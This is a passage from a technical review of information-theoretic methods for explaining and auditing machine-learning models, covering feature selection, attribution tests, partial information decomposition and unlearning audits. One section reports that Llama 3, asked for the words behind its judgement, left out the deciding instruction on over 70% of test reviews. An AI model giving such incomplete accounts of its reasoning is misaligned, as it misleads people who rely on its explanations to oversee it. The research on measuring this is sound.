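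Other researchers soon got different results. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "maybe". The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition, and the other two tests use questions about images. The last row comes from the Skywork report and the others from Wang and colleagues.

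| Model and test | Accuracy before / after (%) | Average tokens before / after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 / 68.0 | 15,240 / 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3 / 62.7 | 16,257 / 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 / 64.4 | 14,987 / 12,930 |
| Kimi-VL, EMMA-mini | 34.8 / 27.5 | 5,734 / 2,269 |
| Skywork-R1V3, MMMU | 76.0 / 74.1 | 1,272 / 1,040 |

Most of these models became much more concise with little loss of accuracy, but smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues studied had also learned by imitation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

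In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed similar words in a small model trained by imitation. On MATH500, an easier test than AIME, accuracy hardly changed and answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The studies also suppressed different words. Qian and colleagues' list includes "So", "Let", "Since" and "Therefore", which continue an argument, while the other two studies mainly banned words of doubt and reconsideration. The experiments show that some models rely on certain words, but not that they do so because those words coincide with peaks.

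### How stable the peaks are

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) repeated the analysis on three models and found that the peaks depend heavily on the bandwidth. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of logic problems with at least one peak was 41.5% at a bandwidth of 10, zero at 50 and 60.5% at 200. On mathematics and code, narrow bandwidths mostly put the peaks on punctuation and spaces, while wide ones put them on words such as "So" and "Let". The link between peaks and thinking words is therefore partly a result of the chosen bandwidth.

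The researchers also generated three solutions to each mathematics problem and divided the number of peaks common to all three by the number found in at least one. The average ratio was between 0.09 and 0.28. They define peaks by their position in the text, so some of the low overlap could reflect different wording.

Yauw and colleagues conclude that problems a model solves reliably have fewer peaks, but their figures for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest the opposite. They count a problem as reliably solved only if all three answers are correct and the solutions share at least one peak. This definition excludes the roughly 53% of problems that had no peaks, which made up most of the comparison group. The reliably solved problems must therefore have more peaks, largely because of the definition.

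### Entropy from a binary autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, train a small network to replace each activation with a string of zeros and ones, for which entropy is easier to calculate.

1. Multiply the activation by a matrix, producing four times as many numbers as it had.
2. Replace negative numbers with 0 and all others with 1.
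3. Rebuild the activation from these bits with a second matrix.
4. Train both matrices to make the reconstruction accurate, while penalising the total entropy of the bits and any correlation between them.

The sum of the entropies of the individual bits then estimates the entropy of the code. The formula in the paper leaves out the term for zeros, so it would give an entropy of half a bit, instead of one, for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On artificial data made from a known number of independent random bits, the method recovered the right entropy. Without the penalties on entropy and correlation, the estimates were clearly too high.

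Cho and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.2-1B's activations on 262,144 texts. At each layer, the entropy of a token's activation rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers, entropy was higher and levelled off later. The researchers interpret this as limited bandwidth, meaning that each layer can hold only so much information about the context.

Counting how often each complete code occurs could never give more than 18 bits, because there are only 2¹⁸ texts. Adding the entropies of single bits avoids that limit only by assuming the bits are independent. The penalty discourages correlation between pairs of bits, which is not enough to ensure independence. For example, if two fair bits are independent and a third is 1 exactly when they differ, every pair is uncorrelated, but the sum is 3 bits and the true entropy is 2.

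In a second experiment, the model classified the sentiment of sentences after seeing solved examples. With more examples, accuracy rose and the entropy of the last token's activation fell. Cho and colleagues suggest that examples help by removing information irrelevant to the task. But converting activations to zeros and ones discards small differences, as binning does. Activations for sentences with the same sentiment may have moved closer together, with the details of each sentence still present in differences too small for the code to record.

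## Selecting and scoring the input features behind a prediction

Explaining why a model rejected a particular loan application means identifying the few input features that account for that prediction. This can be treated as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the small set of features that has the highest mutual information with the model's output.

### Learning which features to show

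Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a neural network, the selector, to pick *k* features from each input. If X_S stands for the selected features and Y for the model's output, the goal is to

maximise I(X_S; Y) over all selectors that pick *k* features

The user chooses *k*. Because Y is the model's output and not the correct answer, the method can also explain mistakes.

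Trying every subset is impossible, because a 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets of ten words. The mutual information is also unknown, because it depends on how likely each output is given only part of the input. Chen and colleagues therefore used two approximations.

1. A second network, the predictor, estimates the output from the selected features, with all the others set to zero. As with a probe, H(Y) minus the predictor's average loss is a lower bound on I(X_S; Y). H(Y) is fixed, so reducing the loss raises the bound.
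2. Gradient-based training needs smooth changes, but a feature is either in the set or out of it. The selector therefore gives each feature a score, adds random noise, divides by a small constant (0.1) and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, as attention does. Nearly all the weight usually falls on one feature. After *k* such draws, each feature keeps its largest weight, and the predictor receives the input multiplied by these weights.

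After training, the *k* features with the highest scores form the explanation. Explaining an input takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and SHAP run the original model thousands of times for each one.

The 2018 experiments used small models. Ten selected words were enough to reproduce a film-review classifier's label on over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% in an earlier study where people read whole reviews. Four of 49 image patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of the labels from a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s.

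### A bit that passes through the choice alone

High scores like these do not necessarily mean that the selected features matter. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that when a selector and predictor are trained together, the choice of features can itself encode the prediction.

Suppose an input has five independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model ignores features 1 and 2 and outputs yes when at least two of features 3, 4 and 5 are +1. A selector that may show only one feature can compute the model's answer, then show feature 1 for yes and feature 2 for no. The predictor can learn to read the answer from which feature is shown, regardless of its value. The choice of feature therefore conveys 1 bit, which is all the information in the answer, so the explanation gets the highest possible score even though it shows only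 features the model ignores.

A selector that always shows feature 3 does much worse. Feature 3 agrees with the answer three-quarters of the time, so it provides 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits.

A subtler selector shows the first of features 3, 4 and 5 that agrees with the answer. This looks like a sensible explanation because the feature is relevant and its value supports the answer. It also conveys 1 bit, but only because the selector checks the other features and hides any that disagree.

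Chen and colleagues proved that the best selector picks, for each input, the features whose values make the output most predictable. In the proof, the output's probability depends only on the selected values, but the trained predictor can also use their positions, so a selector could still encode the output in its choice of features.

The problem occurs in practice. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) recount in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that some methods in the 2021 experiments on handwritten digits selected a single black background pixel that predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy. They formally define an explanation as encoding if the selector's choice of features gives information about the answer beyond what the values of those features give.

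### Scores that ignore or penalise the code

One remedy is to train the predictor separately, on randomly chosen subsets of features. The choice of features is then unrelated to the answer, so the predictor cannot learn a code from it. Jethani and colleagues used such a predictor to score explanations (EVAL-X) and to train a selector (REAL-X). The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the answer, given the selected values.

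Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that result requires freedom to select as many features as necessary. When explanations must be short, an encoding one can still beat an honest one. They therefore subtract a penalty based on conditional mutual information:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average of I(E; Y | selected values)

Here E is 1 if the selector chooses this particular set of features and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20.

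The table applies these scores to the example with five features. All values are in bits.

| What the selector shows | Information, including the choice | EVAL-X | Penalty before multiplying by α | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always feature 3 | 0.19 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Always feature 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First of 3, 4 and 5 that agrees with the answer | 1 | −0.42 | 0.64 | −13.2 |
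| Feature 1 for yes, feature 2 for no | 1 | −1 | 1 | −21 |

EVAL-X detects the crude code but scores the selector that hides disagreement above the one that always shows feature 3. STRIPE-X reverses that order. It also ranks a constant, irrelevant feature above the selector that hides disagreement, even though that selector points to features the model uses. With a large enough α, every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does, so STRIPE-X is better at detecting hidden information than at measuring usefulness. It also relies on trained models to estimate the penalty, and α multiplies their errors.

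REAL-X can also produce explanations that encode. Puli and colleagues built images from two coloured patches and two animal photographs, in which a colour determined which photograph set the label. When REAL-X could select only one part of the image, it always selected the photograph that set the label and never the colour that determined which photograph mattered. A similar problem could arise in medicine. For patients with chest pain, an abnormal result on a blood test for heart injury makes a heart scan informative, while a normal result makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan hides the reason for choosing it. In both cases, allowing one more feature would let the explanation also show the colour or the blood test result.

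### Adding noise to measure information in bits

Instead of selecting features outright, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, added noise inside an image classifier that was already trained. Their method replaces each number R in one layer's activation with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance that R has across images. If λ is 1, the number passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise passes. For each image, the method adjusts the λ values to minimise

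classification loss + β × information cost

so the cheapest solution keeps only what the classifier needs to recognise the class.

The cost is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z given R and that of pure noise. If R lies *r* standard deviations from its mean, the cost in nats is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1]

At λ = 0.5, an activation at the mean contributes 0.46 bits, and one that is two standard deviations away contributes 1.18 bits. Adding the contributions at each position in the layer and enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a heatmap in bits.

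Averaged over images, the measured information is an upper bound on the mutual information between R and Z, because the calculation treats the numbers in the layer as independent and so counts shared information more than once. If a region has zero bits, the classifier received only noise there and still recognised the class, so it did not need the region's activations. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may still use them when there is no noise. The guarantee that zero-bit regions are unnecessary applies to the layer and not directly to the pixels, since convolution spreads each pixel's influence to neighbouring positions.

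Schulz and colleagues describe bits as an absolute scale for comparing models and images, but the number of bits depends on β and the layer chosen. The classifier usually became almost certain of the target class once the method added noise. The heatmap therefore shows what is enough to support that class after the noise removes the evidence against it.

In one test, the researchers replaced image tiles with a constant value in order of importance and measured how the classifier's output changed. They scored each method by the difference between the results of replacing the least important tiles first and replacing the most important first. With small tiles on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the noise method led with 0.582, against 0.555 for the best alternative. With larger tiles on another classifier, ResNet-50, the noise method came a close second. But the researchers had tuned the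 noise method on this measure and used the published settings for the others, so a small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

Its lead was much larger in a test of whether the highest-scored pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object (0.620 against 0.468 on ResNet-50). A method scores well on that test by finding the object, but the classifier may have used something else. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive, which a classifier might recognise by its tracks.

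### Selecting part of a graph

Graph neural networks make predictions about networks, such as molecules or groups of friends, by passing information along their edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small subgraph that maximises mutual information with the prediction. Since the entropy of the prediction is fixed, this means minimising the uncertainty that remains when the model sees only the subgraph. In practice, the program gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the predicted class more probable, with a penalty for larger subgraphs, so it never estimates mutual information. On artificial graphs where the important edges were known, it was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives. It remains in use, for example in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025). *Towards Faithful and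 Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) criticises methods of this type for relying on the prediction alone to guide the search.

### Scoring words in a prompt

A simpler approach measures the effect of one feature at a time. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, score part of an image by its pointwise mutual information with a class:

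log₂ [ p(class | whole image) / p(class | image with that part unknown) ]

A feature with a positive score is evidence for the class, and one with a negative score is evidence against it. When a classifier mistook a parachute for a balloon, the orange fabric had positive scores and the ropes had negative ones.

When a feature is treated as unknown, the prediction has to be averaged over plausible contents for that feature. In one photograph, a classifier gave a bird's species a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird with random noise reduced this to 0.19, but replacing a patch of background reduced it to 0.16. The background patch had this effect because the noise made the image unlike anything in the training data, not because the background was important. When Yi and colleagues used realistic patches from a generative model instead of noise, changes to the background had little effect.

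*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts. It scores a token by how much knowing it raises the probability of the model's response. The comparison keeps the prompt the same length but lets any token in the vocabulary fill that position. Suppose a model answers "banana" with probability 0.6 when asked for a yellow fruit, and 0.15 on average when the colour is unknown. On Yi and colleagues' scale, "yellow" provides log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of support for "banana". If the prompt also included "the colour of a lemon", each clue could score close to zero because the other would still indicate the colour.

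This method scores a token against the whole response. *Noiser* (2025) instead defines attribution for each generated token as a set of importance scores over all the tokens before it, so a long answer produces many sets of scores.

Measuring the effect of every token takes many runs of the model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduce this computation by removing tokens in a set of training examples and learning how to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect. They report that this performs as well as methods that need many removals for each answer. In a question-answering test, using the scores to cut less important parts of the supplied text improved the answers. The method doesn't use information theory, but it is a practical alternative to methods that do.

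### When the shape of the gap reveals the class

Researchers often test an attribution by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how much accuracy falls. Altered images can confuse a classifier, so a method called ROAR trains a new classifier on them. But the new classifier can learn from the shape of the removed region.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and the test turns it grey. The new classifier only has to find the grey area, so its accuracy stays at 100%, and the result wrongly suggests that the attribution missed the important pixels.

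Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the information in the remaining pixels from the information in the shape. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and X′ the altered image. Then

I(X′;C) = I(X′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|X′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy that the new classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the altered image adds when the mask is already known, and the test should measure this term. The second term is the information that the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask adds when the altered image is already known. If the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, the third term is zero and nothing cancels the second.

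For the object on the left or right, the terms are as follows, in bits.

| How the test fills the gap | I(X′;C\|M) | I(M;C) | I(M;C\|X′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfectly realistic background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To measure the effect on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

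Their remedy, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Neighbours directly beside, above or below the pixel have a weight of 1/6, and diagonal neighbours have a weight of 1/12. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the method solves for all their values together. This makes the gaps much harder to see, though not invisible.

The change affected the ranking of attribution methods. The table compares Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, with three variants that combine IG scores over noisy copies of the input. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst.

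| How the test fills the gap | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | IG, IG-Var, IG-SQ, IG-SG | IG-SG, IG, IG-SQ, IG-Var |
| Average of neighbours plus noise | IG-SG, IG, IG-SQ, IG-Var | IG-SG, IG, IG-SQ, IG-Var |

With a fixed colour, IG-SG was worst when the test removed important pixels first and best when it removed unimportant ones first. Leakage can explain this, because IG-SG's masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy. Leaked information keeps accuracy high, which counts against a method in the first test and in its favour in the second.

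Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is right. Puli and colleagues showed that ROAR gives its best score to an explanation that includes the deciding feature but omits the feature that made it decisive. Replacing removed features with more realistic values would not solve this, because once the deciding feature is removed, the other feature doesn't predict the class by itself. Accuracy therefore falls to chance, and the explanation appears complete.

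### Explanations that a language model gives in words

Language models can also explain their predictions by quoting the words that mattered. Puli and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the film's sentiment and for every word it had based its choice on.

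For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending was an instruction to swap the adjectives, the model selected only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the right adjective but left out the ending that determined which adjective was right. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78 nats, while an explanation that doesn't encode cannot score below −0.69 nats on this task. This is clear evidence of an omission, but it comes from one 2024 model and one sentence pattern, so it doesn't show how often current models do the same.

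Quoted words also cannot show intermediate steps. For a question about who won an event three years after her debut in 2021, highlighting the date does not show that the model calculated 2024. A free-text explanation could state that step, but it could also reveal the answer without showing how the model reached it. STRIPE-X doesn't apply directly to free text, which has no clear division between the selected values and the choice to select them. Puli and colleagues leave scoring such explanations to future work.

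### Choosing among evaluation metrics

The number of proposed metrics is itself a problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications and sorts their automatic metrics into 41 groups. It classifies these by the type of explanation, by what the evaluation requires, and by the quality being tested, such as fidelity to the model, plausibility to people, consistency or brevity.

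Their review explains why looking at a few heatmaps isn't enough. If a heatmap highlights the background, the model may be using the background, or the explanation may be wrong. A heatmap that highlights the object can also mislead, because a faulty explanation may hide a faulty model. Human judgement still matters for testing whether explanations help people, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. The 84.4% agreement from people who read ten selected words and the 0.620 score for finding the object in a photograph are mainly evidence of plausibility.

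## Separating shared, unique and joint information

The mutual information between a set of sources and a prediction is a single number, so it doesn't show how the sources work together. In the table, the target Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each figure gives the information about Y in bits.

| Relationship between the sources and Y | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
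| Both are copies of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ is a copy of Y and X₂ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or: Y is 1 if the two sources differ and 0 if they match | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If X₁ and X₂ are copies of each other, the second adds no information about the target to what the first provides. If they are independent fair bits and the target is their exclusive-or, neither provides any information about the target alone, but together they determine it, like an encrypted label and its key.

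The difference between shared and joint information matters when researchers remove parts of a model to find out what they do. If two parts hold copies of the same bit, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless. When the bit is instead the exclusive-or of the two parts, removing either one destroys all the information, so each seems to hold the whole bit.

### Three equations for four unknowns

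Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the total into four parts. Redundancy (R) is information that either source provides. Unique information (U₁ and U₂) comes from one source and not the other. Synergy (S) is available only from both sources together. The parts satisfy

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, but three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives

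I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R − S

so the usual quantities determine only the difference between redundancy and synergy. For the two copies this difference is 1, and for exclusive-or it is −1. As long as no part may be negative, the copies must have one bit of redundancy and exclusive-or one bit of synergy.

Most cases are less clear. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the target is three independent fair bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit encrypted with a random key. The other contains the second bit and the key. The sources provide 2 bits and 1 bit separately and 3 bits together, so R − S is zero, even though both sources contain the second bit and the third can be recovered only by combining them.

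### Competing definitions

To complete the decomposition, someone has to define one of the four parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy:

R = Σ p(y) × min[ D(p(x₁|y) ‖ p(x₁)), D(p(x₂|y) ‖ p(x₂)) ]

For each value of the target, one measure of shared information takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about that value. Because it compares only the amounts, it can count information as shared even when the two sources provide different information.

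Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014 that unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the target separately. Their method considers every joint distribution Q of the three variables that keeps the true relationship between X₁ and Y and between X₂ and Y. Then

U₁ = minimum over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂)

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − minimum over Q of I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y)

where I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂) is the information that X₁ adds about Y once X₂ is known. Synergy is the part of the total that can disappear while each source keeps its own relationship with the target.

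The table shows both definitions, with the parts in the order R / U₁ / U₂ / S.

| Example | Total bits | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Y is 1 only if two fair bits are both 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 / 0 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0 / 0 / 0.50 |
| Y is a pair of independent bits and each source is one of them | 2 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 / 0 |

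In the last row, the sources have nothing in common, so Bertschinger and colleagues' answer is more sensible. Williams and Beer's formula gives one shared bit because each source provides one bit, then adds one bit of synergy to reach the correct total.

A simpler definition, minimum mutual information, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). It gives the same results as Williams and Beer's in all four rows. Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that R can be positive under this definition even when the sources are uncorrelated. Redundancy cannot exceed the information either source provides about Y, so this definition gives the highest possible R. It also gives the highest possible synergy, because R − S is fixed.

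Even the third row depends on how synergy is defined. Riedl and Rosas describe another definition, in which synergy is the most information a message could give about Y without revealing anything about either source separately. The best such message indicates whether the two sources differ, and it provides 0.31 bits instead of 0.50.

### Why the number of terms explodes

With three sources, the same information may be available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ combined. Each term of the decomposition corresponds to a list of groups of sources, such as {X₁} and {X₂, X₃}, in which no group contains another. Two sources give 4 terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million.

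A language model may have a thousand attention heads, so researchers simplify the analysis. They can merge components into two groups, decompose every pair and average the results, or calculate one number, such as O-information, for the overall balance of synergy and redundancy.

### Images and text in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures have two natural sources, the image and the text. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied 26 such models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used the averaged image vectors and the averaged text vectors as the sources, and the model's own choice among the answers offered as the target. To find out what each source provided alone, they replaced the other with random noise of matching mean and spread. They used the definition of Bertschinger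 and colleagues and searched for the best Q with a neural network.

Most of the information was either synergy or unique to the text. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| Test | Synergy and accuracy | Text-only information and accuracy | Synergy and the accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
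| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate, while text-only information made little difference to accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low during the training stage that only aligned image vectors with the language model, and rose once the model was trained to follow instructions about images.

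This method's synergy score may measure only the information that the image adds to the text. Replacing the text with noise also removes the question, so the image alone can rarely indicate an answer. In one worked example, all four models then gave every option a probability of 25%. If the image alone provides no information, R and U₁ are both zero, and synergy equals that added information. This would explain why models with high synergy lose more accuracy without the image.

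The scoring could also inflate the correlations. The researchers marked a model wrong if it didn't reply with a letter, and replaced its prediction with an even split if it gave the listed answers too little probability. Poor formatting could therefore lower both accuracy and measured information.

### The synergistic core of attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the pairwise approach to attention heads.

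1. Give the model 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to story ideas, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, record the length of each head's output vector.
3. For each pair of heads, treat their two current values as sources and their two next values as targets. An extension of the decomposition for two targets has 16 terms. Keep the information that is synergistic at both steps and the information that is redundant at both steps.
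4. Average each head's results over all its pairs, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite had the same pattern among its experts, the subnetworks that handle different tokens. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

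The researchers then switched heads off, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the model's next-token probabilities more than switching heads off in random order. In another test, they added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads. This lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

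They also fine-tuned a small mathematics model while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5), with five runs of each. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

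This is good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that synergy makes them important. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. Comparing the synergistic heads with others from the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. The measurement also discards the direction of each output vector, so a head could pass on completely different content without changing its recorded value.

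### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning. The two sets of activations are the sources, and the target is whether a text belonged to the data to be forgotten. They call the redundant information, which both versions of the model contain, "residual knowledge", and the information unique to the original model "unlearned knowledge".

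Their definition of redundancy resembles usable information. They trained one linear probe on each version's final-layer activations, using an objective that rewarded accuracy and penalised disagreement between the probes. Redundancy is the label's entropy minus the two probes' average loss.

The table gives results for invented author profiles, with Llama first and Gemma second. Forget quality, the usual measure of success, compares the model's outputs with those of a model that was never trained on the data.

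| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.72 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 / 1.00 | not given | 0.002 / 0.003 |

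On Gemma, NPO has much better forget quality than RMU but leaves three times as much residual information. The retrained models serve as a control, because residual information would have stayed high in them too if the probes could recognise the forgotten texts by topic or style alone.

The exact numbers are less reliable. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, however, it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, and this 0.26-bit difference is larger than the gap between some of the methods.

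Measuring residual knowledge also has some practical value. The measure correlated with the success of two attacks that recover forgotten data (0.45 to 0.71 across three model families), more strongly than an existing test for memorised text did (0.24 to 0.51). Goel and colleagues then made the model decline questions for which both probes confidently detected forgotten data. With RMU on Llama, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, while a measure of general usefulness fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

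### Repetition in reasoning traces

Halder and colleagues use the decomposition to find steps in a chain of reasoning that only repeat earlier ones. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. They label a step repetitive if its redundancy exceeds a chosen constant times the larger of its unique information and its synergy.

A single chain of reasoning has no probability distribution, so a language model writes up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, each with different numbers. The method uses a small separate model to turn each text into a vector, then sorts the vectors into ten clusters. It then applies the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues to the cluster labels.

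On a benchmark where people had marked redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time. Cosine similarity between the current and earlier steps reached about 52%, and a score based on the change in next-token entropy reached about 48%.

The small number of samples is a concern because three variables with ten clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 versions can cover. In one example with 1,000 versions, doubling the number of clusters raised the estimated synergy of a step from 0.12 to 0.34, although the largest part stayed the same.

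The number of repetitive steps in a trace correlated strongly with its length (0.73 to 0.95 on school mathematics problems). The correlation is higher partly because longer traces tend to have more steps to count, and partly because the researchers averaged traces of similar length before calculating it.

In a more practical test, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 problems, choosing one of two solutions to each. Training on the less repetitive solutions made the model's answers shorter, and accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. They did not report whether always choosing the shorter solution would have worked as well.

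### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

People often call a capability emergent when a system can do something that its parts apparently cannot. Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence need a test based on information decomposition.

1. Researchers apply "emergence" and "synergy" to interacting attention heads, teams of AI agents and people working with AI, but mean different things by them. Nobody can properly compare or refute the resulting claims.
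2. What the claims have in common is the idea that the whole is more than the sum of its parts.
3. In terms of information, this means that the parts together reveal something about an outcome that they do not reveal separately. Decomposition isolates this as synergy, whereas simpler measures mix it with redundancy.
4. A system's behaviour is therefore emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

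The argument depends mostly on the third premise, but synergy seems to arise too easily to capture what people mean by emergence. Suppose two copies of a fair bit are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. Each provides 0.53 bits of information about the original bit, and together they provide 0.74. Both definitions in the earlier table give 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.21 of synergy, so two people who have never met would have synergy simply because they make different mistakes.

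The word "only" in the conclusion makes synergy a necessary condition, which is easier to defend than a sufficient one. But in their examples, Riedl and Rosas treat any positive amount of synergy as sufficient.

One of their tests for a system that changes over time uses a measurement V of the whole system and the states X₁, …, Xₙ of its parts:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

A positive Ψ means that the whole carries more information about its own future than the parts do when their separate contributions are added up. A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information repeatedly. For example, if ten agents all hold the same unchanging bit and V is that bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

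In an earlier experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was significantly positive. The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, though neither did alone, which suggests that a group needs both different roles and a common aim.

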